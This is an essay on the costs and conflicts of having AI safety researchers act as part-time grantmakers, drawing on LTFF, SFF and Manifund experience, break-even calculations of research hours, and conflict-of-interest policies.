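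This can happen even when a grantmaker is completely fair. Suppose the average applicant deserves 4 out of 10, and the grantmaker funds anyone they estimate at 7 or more. A former mentee and a stranger both deserve an 8. The grantmaker knows the mentee well, so their estimate moves 90% of the way from the average to the truth and reaches 7.6. They have only a few pages from the stranger, so that estimate moves 40% of the way and stops at 5.6. The mentee gets the money and the stranger doesn't, although they are equally good. After a long conversation and two calls to referees, the stranger's estimate might move 80% of the way, to 7.2, which is enough. Kagan was therefore right to connect insularity with the shortage of time. (Funding a former mentee may also be a conflict of interest, which is a separate problem.)

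Contacts also overlap, so several grants to one project may reflect a single opinion. According to Manifund, Hubinger decided to fund Timaeus first, and Weinberg and Kidd then added money because he had endorsed it. Kidd's program had trained Hoogland. A larger funder who saw four names on the grant could easily have overestimated how many of them had judged the project independently.

Letting anyone apply to a fund can bring in projects that grantmakers wouldn't have found, but they still have to find out whether applicants they don't know are any good. Bergal replaced the LTFF's three rounds a year with applications at any time, and guessed that this had improved the fund's impact considerably by bringing in projects that other funders never saw. EA Funds makes the same case for the Transformative AI Fund, and expects many of its best grants to go to projects that its staff wouldn't have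 thought to ask for. But the LTFF already accepted open applications when Kagan saw the problem. It received 878 in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020, and a small group of part-timers had to assess them.

Manifund chooses regrantors whose networks differ, looking for people in different cities, subjects and competing AI companies. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* asks for more people with diverse networks in 2026. Manifund may also recruit scouts, or build a database of everyone in AI safety and have language models suggest who should apply.

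This has worked to some extent. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and Kidd paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Yet seven of the eight best-funded projects in the 2025 cycle had backing from at least two regrantors, and three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for that year came from organisations it had previously funded. Regrantors may agree because a project is obviously good, but they may also mostly hear about the same projects.

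There is hardly any data on how many recipients the grantmakers already knew. One Long-Term Future Fund manager who wrote up 14 grants in 2019 had never dealt directly with about six of the recipients, which suggests some contact with the others. Some ties were close. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) includes a grant to someone who had cofounded a software company with the manager who described the grant. These figures can't show whether familiarity helped, because nobody has published how many of the rejected applicants the managers knew. A fund could find out by recording whether the evaluator had met each applicant, then comparing success rates among proposals that an outside reader had scored equally.

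Even without those figures, Kagan's objection is stronger against some arrangements than others. If busy researchers run the main fund that strangers can apply to, a stranger they overlook may have nowhere else to apply. A regrantor with $50,000 who funds three former colleagues does much less harm if there is also a well-staffed open fund and donors don't cut its budget to pay for the regrants.

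## What the work costs in research time

After a researcher finds a promising project, someone still has to read the proposal, talk to the applicant and perhaps follow up for months. If the researcher does this, the time usually comes out of an already full week. The hours vary widely between programs, and in at least one, evaluators have spent several times as many hours as they agreed to.

### How many hours

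Manifund asks for the least time, suggesting that a regrantor have at least five hours a month for meeting people, looking into grants and keeping in touch with recipients. It also thinks very busy people can do well if their day job already brings them good projects.

In August 2023, Bergal estimated that LTFF managers spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the job and thought the figure might be falling. The fund had asked for at least five hours, but in practice managers did less. Over a 50-week year, Bergal's range comes to 150 to 500 hours, so even the low end is more than twice Manifund's minimum.

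Oliver Habryka estimated that the fund's part-timers and its few paid hours added up to about one and a half full-time people, who made roughly 250 grants a year (Linch and colleagues). At 2,000 hours per full-time year, that is 12 hours per grant. But most applications were rejected, and there were 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so the average one got less than three and a half hours. Habryka guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy had seven or eight full-time staff for 350 to 450 grants, which is closer to 40 hours per grant. Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, so the part-timers weren't necessarily quicker at the same work, but they had much less time to assess applicants they didn't know.

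The strongest complaints about hours concern the SFF, which told evaluators in its 2026 round to expect 30 hours of work. One of the six on the main track, a first-timer called Zach, wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. The organisers gave evaluators one hour to skim 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. Evaluators also had to enter assessments of at least 50 applications, and spending all 30 hours on those would have allowed at most 36 minutes each. Evaluators in the 2024 round also had three or four three-hour meetings.

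Another evaluator from the round endorsed Zach's criticisms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has done the job four times, also found them valid, though his overall view of the SFF is more positive. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that he has always spent more than the 30 hours, and sometimes several times more. He felt short of time even though he already knew the process and many of the applicants, and a working researcher would have faced the same number of applications.

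The SFF's organisers replied that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the detailed work among themselves. There had been about 120 proposals the year before, and the required work was otherwise the same. The organisers corrected several of Zach's other points but did not say how long evaluators had spent on the work.

The 2026 SFF round also used AI to try to save time. An organiser counted between five and ten uses, including a tool that suggested improvements to evaluators' notes. Mowshowitz thought the tools helped a lot and saw further gains during the round, but the number of applications had grown faster than the time saved. He had described a similar problem in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). With some help from Claude, he had evaluated well over 100 charities in the time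 he had been given for less than half as many in 2021. Applications in 2026 were so long that Zach thinks he read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Summaries reduce the reading, but evaluators have to judge the applications themselves, a task AI models still do poorly.

Lightcone Commons tells its evaluators to expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. Someone who took part in four rounds in their first year would spend at least 120 to 170 hours. Staff rate the applications first, and evaluators can ignore any outside their own field, as Mowshowitz intends to do.

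Shorter lists may not keep the hours down, because so much money depends on each evaluator's decisions, roughly $1 million at SFF in 2024. Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator may be allocating as much money as they will earn in their lifetime, and wondered how long anyone would spend on that. SFF donors also wait until the end of a round to decide how much to give on each evaluator's advice, and Zach thought evaluators who put in more time tended to have more money given on theirs. A conscientious researcher in that position will find it hard to stop at 30 hours.

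### Broken concentration

Sixty hours of grantmaking in one block probably takes less time away from research than 60 hours in small pieces. If a researcher does the work in 240 sessions of 15 minutes, and needs another 15 minutes after each to get back into a difficult problem, they lose 120 hours of research, twice the time they would record as grantmaking. No funder has published figures on such interruptions, so the size of the effect is a guess, but grantmakers complain about it.

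Mowshowitz said that the SFF's procedures took up a large part of the 30 hours because evaluators had to return to every application several times and do many jobs in small chunks. The LTFF's managers had a similar problem after the fund began taking applications at any time. When there were three rounds a year, they could plan around a busy stretch. Afterwards, each application had its own deadline, and managers had to work steady hours to keep up. The change brought the fund better projects, but it made the managers' job harder to combine with research.

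Regrantors can wait for a quiet week to make grants, but they may never get round to it, which takes no research time but leaves the money idle. A commenter on Bergal's post had heard from someone at Manifund that it was easy to find people willing to be regrantors, but harder to get them to give out grants. Another commenter suggested that regrantors put down a deposit, perhaps $2,000 on a $100,000 budget, and get it back once they had spent half the budget.

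### Bergal's doubt

As chair of the LTFF, Bergal had trouble hiring fund managers, especially for technical alignment. Candidates generally wanted to focus on their own work, and Bergal herself was "not sold" on people who do good direct work, such as research, also becoming fund managers. She wrote that this had made her bad at persuading them, and that others on the fund felt differently.

Joel Becker found this puzzling. If experts' time is so valuable, and the grants near the cut-off are all about equally good, the fund should care less about expertise. It could then choose from many more people, and hiring should be easy.

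Bergal agreed in theory, but her experience had been different. Weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or missed something that made a grant bad. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, disputed Becker's premise. He thought quite a few grants that looked borderline to some managers looked harmful to others, particularly more experienced ones.

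Their answers make Bergal's position harder to act on. She wanted managers with expert judgement but doubted that people who had it should spend their time on grantmaking. Hiring managers with less expertise but more time, as Rebecca Kagan recommended, saves researchers' hours only if nobody has to redo the work, and Bergal often had to redo it at the LTFF.

The choices of managers who had done the job support her to some extent. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger both joined the LTFF as permanent managers and left within a few years, and Bergal says that managers generally left to put their other work first. Kagan was an exception, leaving because her seat on the board of the fund's parent charity took up too much of her time after FTX collapsed.

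Gleave and Hubinger both left the LTFF, but both also became Manifund regrantors. Bergal cited Gleave as an example of people who prefer choosing a few exciting grants in their own time to owing a fund several hours every week. The LTFF job had also become less enjoyable. As applications piled up, managers stopped discussing grants with each other, and the fund became what Bergal called a "solitary grantmaking machine". Gleave and Hubinger's departures are therefore better evidence against a weekly commitment like the LTFF's than against researchers making grants at all.

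Applicants also wait longer when grantmakers work part-time. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of the LTFF's applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer. The mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal said this was partly because part-time managers had no boss to hold them to deadlines and some, including her, worked unreliable hours. Parikh said he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, which had full-time staff, so part-time work was probably only one of the causes.

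### The required gain

Suppose a researcher spends *h* hours directing *B* dollars, and an hour of their research is worth *w* dollars. They give up research worth *h* × *w*. If they make the money do a fraction *u* more good than it would have done in someone else's hands, they add *u* × *B*. They break even when the two are equal, so the required gain is

*u* = *h* × *w* / *B*.

Here *w* is the amount a donor would have to add to the other grantmaker's budget to make up for one lost hour of research. This is different from the researcher's hourly pay, so a brilliant researcher on a modest salary can have a very high *w*.

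If a regrantor's research is worth $2 million a year, each hour is worth $1,000, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. A regrantor who spends Manifund's minimum of 60 hours a year on grantmaking therefore gives up research worth $60,000. To make up for this, the regrantor would have to increase the value of a $100,000 grant budget by 60%. A $350,000 budget, which is close to what Neel Nanda gave per year in Manifund's 2025 cycle, would need a 17% increase. If the research is worth $10 million a year, the same budgets would need increases of 300% and 86%.

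Programs can be compared by the dollars they grant per hour of work. The table still values research at $1,000 an hour. For the LTFF, it divides the $9.1 million granted in the year to March 2023 by the hours of one and a half full-time people, using Habryka's staffing figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main track to distribute $10 million to $20 million in 2026 with six evaluators. The table assumes that the evaluators distribute equal shares and work three times the promised 30 hours.

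| Arrangement | Money directed per hour | Required gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantor, 60 hours on $100,000 | $1,700 | 60% |
| Regrantor, 60 hours on $350,000 | $5,800 | 17% |
| LTFF manager | $3,000 | 33% |
| SFF evaluator, 90 hours | $19,000 to $37,000 | 3% to 5% |

The SFF's overworked evaluators thus need the smallest improvement in grant decisions to justify their time, but they may not achieve it. Someone who spends 20 minutes on an application may decide no better than a competent generalist would. Spending fewer hours reduces the improvement a researcher needs to make, but it may also reduce the improvement they do make.

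Small grants are the hardest to justify, because talking with an applicant takes about as long whether they want $5,000 or $50,000. If the conversation takes three hours and the researcher's time is worth $1,000 an hour, the gain needed to justify it is 60% of the smaller grant but only 6% of the larger one. A researcher can save much of this time by making small grants only to people they already know well, but this has the drawbacks that Kagan described.

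### What an hour of research is worth

The answer now depends on *w*, and estimates of it vary widely. In September 2023, a reader asked the LTFF's managers how much extra money in the field in 2028 would be worth more than one additional full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. Lauro Langosco's "wild guess" was between $500,000 and $10 million. Daniel Eth, another manager, estimated $1 million to $2 million for a researcher who was only just worth funding. He thought a decent number of people were worth ten times that, and very few were worth a hundred times that.

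It is tempting to put these figures straight into the formula, but they cover all of a researcher's future work, not one year of it. Eth showed how he got his:

1. A marginal alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year.
2. If money can earn 10% a year, paying that salary forever takes $1 million today.
3. By 2028, five years later, $1 million would have grown to $1.6 million.

If we run the same steps backwards, $2 million in 2028 is worth $1.24 million in 2023. Spread over ten years, that is about $125,000 of research a year, or $62 an hour, a sixteenth of the $1,000 in the example. The hourly figure is higher for anyone who expects AI to make human research irrelevant before long, because the same value is then spread over fewer years. If only the first five years count, it is about $125 an hour.

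The next table shows the required gain for a regrantor who spends 60 hours, using Eth's method and his upper guess for the marginal researcher.

| Value of a year's research | Compared with the marginal researcher | Value per hour | Gain on $100,000 | Gain on $350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | the same | $62 | 4% | 1% |
| $1.25 million | 10 times | $625 | 38% | 11% |
| $2 million | 16 times | $1,000 | 60% | 17% |
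| $10 million | 80 times | $5,000 | 300% | 86% |

Manifund doesn't recruit marginal researchers. Nanda and Ethan Perez could each easily be as valuable as ten or more of the researchers Eth had in mind, so $1,000 an hour is reasonable for them, though high for most of the field. The $5,000 row would apply only to the few people near the top of Eth's scale.

Newer estimates don't narrow the range much. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism valued the lifetime work of a typical junior hire at an average of $2.0 million and that of a senior hire at $7.3 million. If a year's work is worth 10% of the lifetime value, this is about $100 and $365 an hour, which fits the LTFF managers' guesses quite well.

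They also estimated that their organisation would lose $272,000 if it left a junior post empty and $1.45 million if it left a senior one empty. If it could hire their second choice instead, the losses fell to $89,000 and $455,000. The empty post is the better comparison for a researcher who makes grants, since nobody else does the missing 60 hours. The question didn't specify how long the post would stay empty. If it was a year, the senior figure comes to $725 an hour.

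Most of these respondents worked on building the effective altruism community, not on alignment. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, several found the questions too hard, and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The averages also depend heavily on a few very high answers.

People closer to alignment gave a far lower figure. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in the field to compare the value of various goods, and kept 50 sets of answers. The median respondent thought one more technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS was worth the same as giving a good grantmaker $125,000. Even if all of that value came in the graduate's first year, it would be only $62 an hour.

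That price is for a newcomer who may leave the field and will need their salary funded, so it is probably too low for an established researcher who already has a job. One commenter thought the best people who fitted the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could have more than 10,000 times the impact of the worst. If so, an average is of very little use for judging any particular regrantor.

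At the other extreme, a first-year university student calculated in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who donates about $5 million a year to global health charities. The formula, however, needs a value in alignment grants. The student also used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe from a forecasting group that had actually estimated 25%, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

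A sensible guess for the value of an hour of research therefore seems to be a few hundred dollars for an established researcher, and $1,000 or more for the best. On a small budget, better judgement alone would seldom justify that cost. In the earlier comparison with a full-time grantmaker, better judgement made the researcher's choices worth 6% to 12% more. On a $100,000 budget, that is a gain of $6,000 to $12,000, which justifies 60 hours of work only if an hour of research is worth less than $100 to $200.

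A regrantor can add much more value by knowing of projects that others would miss. If the regrantor's projects are twice as good as a professional's last few grants, a 60% gain requires that the professional would have missed at least 60% of them. On a budget of $350,000, the required gain is smaller, and it is enough for the professional to have missed one in six.

### Whether the hours really come out of research

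The formula assumes that every hour of grantmaking replaces an average hour of research. If some of the hours come from evenings and weekends, the required gain falls in proportion. A regrantor who takes half of the 60 hours from leisure needs a 30% gain instead of 60%. Nobody has published a record of where the hours come from. Even hours taken from leisure may reduce research output. LTFF managers who left to put their main work first evidently felt that grantmaking competed with it, and a researcher who gives up rest may do worse research the next day.

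The last hour of a researcher's week is also probably worth less than an average one, because researchers who lose five hours a month can cut their least useful meetings first. If the lost hours are worth half the average, the gain needed to justify losing them halves too. Linchuan Zhang made a similar point about Bergal's two jobs. He thought her fifth hour at the LTFF should matter more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy, given the sizes of the two organisations, though he was confused about how the numbers added up and didn't know what she worked on at Open Philanthropy.

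That comparison is between two grantmaking jobs, and it may not apply to research. Losing a few hours just before a deadline can leave a paper unfinished, and an interruption in the middle of a hard problem sets a researcher back by longer than the interruption itself. A regrantor can avoid the worst of this by not working on grants during busy periods, but an LTFF manager with grantmaking deadlines had less choice.

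Reading proposals might also make someone better at choosing their own research problems. A researcher who spends 60 hours on grants would make up for the lost research if what they learned made their remaining 1,940 hours about 3% more productive. The nearest thing to evidence is again from Bergal, whose work for the LTFF improved her other grantmaking job, at Open Philanthropy. LTFF applications gave her a better idea of what people wanted to work on, and the experience led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster and look into some areas sooner. No researcher-grantmaker has reported a comparable change in their experiments, and mentoring or reading new papers could teach a researcher much the same.

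The formula also leaves out the time a full-time grantmaker saves when a researcher assesses a proposal instead. When full-time grantmakers are as scarce as they were at Open Philanthropy in 2023, each hour a researcher takes over can free one of them to work on a much larger grant. If a researcher's hour is worth $1,000, a full-time grantmaker's is worth $500, and both would need equally long, the net cost is $500 an hour. The required gain on $100,000 then falls from 60% to 30%. The saving disappears if the full-time grantmaker has to check the researcher's work afterwards.

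## The awkwardness of judging peers

Alignment research is a small field, so a researcher who turns down an application will probably meet the applicant again. The applicant may become a coauthor, review the researcher's next paper, run a lab where the researcher wants to work, or compete with the researcher for the same discovery. Knowing this, the researcher may praise weak work, withhold criticism or avoid the applicant. They may also judge a competitor too harshly.

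Judging peers can damage working relationships even if every grant goes to the best project, because rejected applicants still have to work alongside the person who rejected them. This problem is separate from favouritism, where a grantmaker funds the wrong project because of a personal tie.

### Rejections without reasons

Linchuan Zhang had been a part-time LTFF manager for about four months when he wrote *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). He found that when the fund rejected applications within its scope, it was mostly because the applicant didn't seem capable enough in general or had skills that didn't suit the project, though he acknowledged that the fund sometimes misjudged people. Giving a stranger such a reason is unpleasant, and a researcher who gives it to a colleague also has to keep working with them.

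Zhang advised against detailed feedback mainly because of the time it takes. A few quick comments rarely change someone's plans, and even long conversations seldom turn a rejected project into an excellent one. One commenter thought short explanations were quick to write but could make an applicant very angry. To avoid this, a grantmaker has to word them carefully and perhaps show them to colleagues, which takes time. Another commenter warned that an insulted applicant might spend the next five years telling everyone how unpleasant the grantmaker was.

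Some applicants would rather have the criticism. One had spent about 50 hours on proposals, which funders had rejected around four times without explanation, and planned to apply again. If they had known why, they might have improved the next application or decided not to send it. Someone else suggested sending all rejected applicants the same list of ten common reasons, so that they could work out which applied to them.

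When a fund doesn't explain its rejections, people also guess at the reasons. Zhang kept hearing that the LTFF didn't fund work on a certain subject or in a certain place, when usually it had doubted the particular people who applied. Someone who believed such a rumor might never submit a good project.

Grantmakers are also reluctant to say which of their grants were poor. In a public question session that Linch and colleagues held for the LTFF in 2023, Neel Nanda asked the fund's managers which past grants they disagreed with. Daniel Eth would only say that the fund had supported too much work on biological risks and too little on AI. Caleb Parikh explained that criticising a particular applicant might look like "punching down", or attacking someone with less power, and would make applying riskier than the applicant had expected. Withholding such criticism is considerate towards applicants,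 but it makes the fund's judgement hard for outsiders to check and stops other grantmakers learning from its mistakes.

People who criticise funders hold back too. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach wrote that several of his fellow evaluators had been predictably bad choices, but he didn't name them. One reader still thought the post had damaged the SFF's reputation and that a private note might have been better. Another evaluator from the same round wanted to write about what had concerned them most, but agreed to the SFF's suggestion that they wait until it had settled its policy.

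### When colleagues start asking for money

A grantmaker has a lot of power over an applicant who needs the money for rent. *Uncommon career advice* describes rejection as "I got fired by someone I have never met". An applicant rejected by a colleague may have to see them again the following week.

Applicants may also take a grantmaker's opinions too seriously. Zhang worried that younger people in particular vastly overrated his judgement relative to their own knowledge of their situation. This could easily distort ordinary conversations between researchers. A student who hears over lunch that their experiment looks dull can argue back or ignore the remark, but may drop the experiment instead if the other person might pay their salary next year.

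Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living and depends on knowing what others really think. In his post on Lightcone Commons, he feared that joining as an evaluator could damage his "epistemic environment" and that of the other evaluators. Someone who hopes for a grant has a reason to hide a failed experiment, agree with the evaluator's arguments or disparage a competing group.

A researcher who makes grants could lose even more, because researchers need colleagues to tell them when a result is wrong, and a junior colleague who wants a grant may keep quiet. Talking to other researchers is also less useful for finding projects if every conversation turns into a pitch.

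Mowshowitz says this hasn't happened to him at the SFF, which has made him less worried. But flattery is hard for its recipient to notice. A Manifund regrantor who gave away about $50,000 had similar fears and saw only a small change in how people behaved. A full-time grantmaker in animal advocacy noticed a large change. Almost from one month to the next, acquaintances wanted to catch up and seemed to find the grantmaker's jokes funnier, and the grantmaker began to suspect that friendly messages had another purpose. Budget size may explain some of the difference, but these are only three people's impressions.

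Mowshowitz also expects wealthy new donors to worry about their friendships once they start giving money away. Using evaluators can protect these donors, but the evaluators then face some of the same problem.

Praise also becomes less informative when money is involved. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka suggested that many effective altruists strongly endorse Longview because they fear its donors' money would otherwise not go to charity. Habryka was planning a competing service at the time, so his suspicion is weak evidence, but a donor would struggle to tell such an endorsement from a sincere one.

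Zhang deals with this by trying not to become too friendly with grantees, because he would probably have to withdraw from decisions about close friends. He calls this "recusals in reverse". He also thinks grantees shouldn't feel grateful to him, because the money isn't his and he doesn't want a culture in which people exchange grants for favours.

A researcher loses more by keeping a distance from applicants than someone whose main job is grantmaking, because the people the researcher should avoid befriending are the ones they write papers with and learn from. Larks, a commenter on Zhang's post, didn't want to be ambushed at conferences by people annoyed about a rejection or hoping for a better decision. A researcher who stays away from conferences for this reason also stops hearing about new projects.

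### A rival's application

Suppose Anna leads a small interpretability team and has $100,000 to give away as a regrantor. Ben, who used to share an office with her, asks for $60,000 to start a group working on the same problem. They want to hire the same three MATS fellows. Anna thinks Ben's plan is too vague to fund.

Anna knows Ben's work and the research area, so she should be a good judge of his proposal. But it's hard for her to reject a friend, and a rejection would also help her compete with him for hires. She can't be sure how much of her doubt comes from wanting to hire the fellows herself. Ben can't be sure either, and may mistake a fair rejection for sabotage. If Anna gives him $20,000 to avoid conflict, she has probably wasted the money, and other funders may take the grant as a recommendation.

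Anna could also tell herself that the field doesn't need a second group. In 2023, Zhang generally welcomed projects that would compete with existing ones, because probably nobody had found the best way to do the work yet. He was more hesitant when several groups would get in each other's way, for example by lobbying the same state government. Anna might decide that hiring from a small pool is similar. But two interpretability teams can check each other's results, which is a good reason to have both.

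In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (2016), Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing tested how people judge their rivals. Balietti explains the set-up in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article for The Conversation. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, every participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money.

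In one version of the experiment, each displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the other, participants whose pictures were displayed had to share the reward, so reviewers could gain by keeping out pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Several reviewers deliberately gave these competing pictures low scores, and reviewers agreed with each other less than in the first version.

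Balietti and his colleagues then collected 23,627 ratings from 620 outsiders. By these ratings, competition led reviewers to reject more good pictures, so their added strictness didn't improve the average quality of the displayed work. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative. Without it, reviewers accepted more poor pictures, so a program that excludes all rivals from its decisions may end up with judges who are too lenient.

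Colleagues would probably be less harsh than the experiment's reviewers, who never had to face the people they had marked down and could earn money directly from a rival's failure. Anna will see Ben again, and rejecting him helps her only if the fellows then join her team. The experiment also didn't test how much friendship softens a judgement. Its results are most relevant to programs that hide the evaluators' names.

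The damage from one unfair score depends on how a program combines scores. If Anna gives Ben's project a 4 when she thinks it deserves a 7, the project's final score falls by one point if the program averages three evaluators' scores, and by three points if she is the only evaluator.

A rival's low score matters much less at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because each evaluator can direct money to the projects they like best. In 2025, the SFF recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers. The whole amount came from one panel of three evaluators, while the main panel of six recommended nothing. An evaluator therefore can't easily block a competitor's grant, but one who is too kind to a friend may be able to get them funded without anyone else's support.

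### Anonymous, collective and public decisions

If Ben never learns who rejected him, Anna can be frank about his plan and remain his friend. But like the reviewers in the experiment, she can also reject a good plan without having to defend the decision. And in a small field, Ben may guess it was her anyway, since only a few people could have written a detailed criticism of his methods.

In 2025, the SFF let three of its twelve evaluators stay anonymous and published the amounts each panel recommended, but not the amounts each evaluator recommended. This hides individual decisions better on a large panel. An applicant who got nothing from a panel with three named members knows that none of them directed any money to the project. A good compromise would be to hide the evaluator's name from applicants but show it to the other evaluators and the program's staff, who could ask whether the evaluator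 is hiring from the same pool of applicants.

If a group makes the decision, Ben has no one person to blame. Anna's colleagues may also notice if she is being unfair, but only if they read the proposal themselves. If only Anna understands interpretability, the others will probably accept her view and present her decision as the group's.

Evaluators can also become rivals. Those at the SFF compete to convince donors, and the 2% fee at Lightcone Commons adds a financial motive. Someone who persuades a donor to move $1 million from another evaluator's recommendations to their own earns $20,000. *The peer review game* describes an experiment by Squazzoni and colleagues in which reviewers rated people for investors deciding whether to trust those people with money. Participants cooperated more when the reviewers had no financial incentive. This is a reason to watch the effects of the fee, although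 it may also persuade good evaluators to take part.

The evidence on public decisions comes from a group more like the alignment field. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek and colleagues had seven to ten members of one laboratory play an online game in which they solved problems and reviewed each other's answers. Players cooperated significantly more when everyone could see how reviewers had behaved, because the players whose answers were reviewed could then reward the reviewers.

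In grantmaking, such rewards could do harm. If Ben can reward Anna with a friendly review or co-authorship of a paper, she has another reason to approve his grant, which is the exchange of favours Zhang wants to avoid.

Publishing the reasons for a grant seems safer. The Manifund regrantor with the $50,000 found that not wanting to look foolish in front of professional peers made them examine their reasoning more closely. Publishing the reasons for a rejection could embarrass Ben, and Parikh's objection would apply.

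Manifund regrantors can often avoid the problem by leaving a proposal alone. But Ben asked Anna directly, so he will notice if she doesn't answer.

### Whether full-time grantmakers would do better

Full-time grantmakers have friends in the field too, and they usually have more power over applicants. In 2023, someone who fell out with the one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy could have lost their chance with the largest funder. A researcher with $100,000 to grant is one funder among several. Suppose four others might support Ben, and each has an independent 30% chance of saying yes. Even if Anna unfairly rejects him, his chance of getting money is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With only one other funder, it would be 30%.

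Funders' decisions aren't independent, because funders ask the same people about applicants. A full-time grantmaker considering Ben's proposal might well call Anna, who knows both him and the subject. Her opinion could then affect far more money than her own $100,000. She would still have this influence without her grant authority, and Ben might never find out that anyone had asked her. When Anna makes grants under her own name, people at least know to check whether she is competing with the applicant.

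Full-time grantmakers have the advantage of not competing with applicants for research hires or discoveries, and they can keep their distance without harming research of their own. Habryka sees that distance as a weakness. He told Chen that professional grantmakers suffer from not experiencing things themselves, and he praised earlier staff at Open Philanthropy who had combined part-time grantmaking with research into which causes to support. Those staff had also published their ideas. Publishing could make rejections less awkward, because applicants would know what a grantmaker believed before they applied and could more easily guess why they were rejected.

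Anna should probably tell Ben right away that they want the same fellows, and pass his proposal to another regrantor. She can still tell him as a friend that the plan is vague, and he will have less reason to suspect her motives. But this works only if another funder has the time and knowledge to judge the proposal.

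## Funding collaborators, mentees and friends

If Ben had been Anna's student instead of her rival, she would have been tempted to fund his vague plan because she liked him, or because his success would reflect well on her.

A conflict of interest is not misconduct. A researcher who has one may still decide fairly, but neither the researcher nor a donor can be sure of that. Most ties that create conflicts also give the grantmaker useful information about the applicant, as the table shows.

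| Tie | What the grantmaker may learn from it | How it could sway the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How well the applicant's organisation is run | The grantmaker profits if the organisation does well |
| Employment | Whether colleagues finish what they start | The grant helps the grantmaker's employer |
| Mentorship | How the applicant responds to mistakes and criticism | The applicant's success reflects well on the mentor |
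| Collaboration | How much of the joint work the applicant really did | The grant pays for a paper with the grantmaker's name on it |
| Friendship | How reliable the applicant is over many years | Refusing a friend is unpleasant |

A funder that asks researchers to find projects through their contacts will also get conflicts of interest. A mentor who has spent two months getting to know a fellow also has a stake in that fellow's success. If a program barred researchers from funding anyone they had worked with, it would prevent a lot of favouritism but lose much of the benefit of using their contacts.

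### The LTFF's draft policy

The LTFF's managers tried to write rules for this in 2020, and Habryka (2020) published a first draft for comment in *Request for Feedback*. The managers expected to make many of their grants to people they already knew, so they limited recusal to a few cases and relied mainly on disclosure.

Under the draft, managers had to withdraw from decisions about close relatives and current romantic or sexual partners, and about former partners for a year after the relationship ended. For most other ties they could vote as long as they disclosed them:

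- They had worked with the applicant on a significant project, which meant roughly one with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work.
- They were close friends with the applicant, and had spent around four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in small groups.
- They shared a home with the applicant, or had been in a substantial relationship with them more than a year earlier.
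- A partner or very close friend worked for the applicant or depended on them for money.
- They were also assessing the applicant for an unrelated job or grant.

Managers didn't have to disclose an ordinary friendship. The draft had no separate category for mentorship, but almost any paper a mentor and a fellow wrote together would count as a significant project, because a full-time researcher works 50 hours in little more than a week.

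The draft added to a broader draft policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the fund at the time. The broader policy was stricter about organisations. Managers couldn't propose a grant to an organisation if it employed them or had done so in the past year, if they had a substantial financial interest in it, or if they sat on its board or had a similar advisory role. They had to leave the decision to others, but they could answer questions neutrally or argue against the grant.

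Managers therefore recused themselves over financial and employment ties, but only disclosed collaborations, mentorships and friendships. One reason may be that board membership is easy to check, while it is hard to say when a colleague becomes a close friend. But a manager could easily care more about a former student than about an organisation they advise twice a year.

Some commenters thought that the passages about dating and drug use would put donors off, or that past relationships should never become public. Habryka wanted the policy to be this specific because he had seen conflicts of interest lead to abuses of power. More than half of those abuses involved romantic relationships, and vague policies hadn't prevented them.

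Under the draft, a manager who turned down a rival or an estranged friend would never have to disclose the tie in public, because the fund published its grants but not its rejections. More detail wouldn't have filled this gap. Habryka acknowledged that it left many decisions without accountability.

### Whether the conflicted manager should step aside

Will Bradshaw, an early commenter, thought the draft was too lax. He wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka replied that recusal was a poor way to deal with conflicts, and explained why over the following months.

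He began with the shortage of expertise. For most applications, only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the people to assess it. One manager usually investigated, and the others provided basic oversight. Ozzie Gooen was surprised that a committee with several members couldn't have one manager act as the applicant's contact and another make the decision. Companies do something similar when an employee recommends a candidate and other people conduct the interview. Gooen's idea works when a second manager understands the subject. The LTFF often didn't have a second manager who did, because about five managers covered the whole field. But the fund could have asked an outside specialist, and it already used outside advisers that year.

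Habryka also pointed out that the manager who understood a project was usually the one with a conflict. This is hard to dispute in a small field, but it depends on how broadly one defines a conflict. An interpretability researcher may know most of the people who apply for interpretability grants, but will have written papers with only a few. If managers had to withdraw only for current collaborators, recent mentees and close friends, they could still judge most applications in their area. Habryka's argument is much stronger against Bradshaw's rule for close friends than against Bradshaw's rule for collaborators, and Habryka conceded that Bradshaw was plausibly right about some collaborations.

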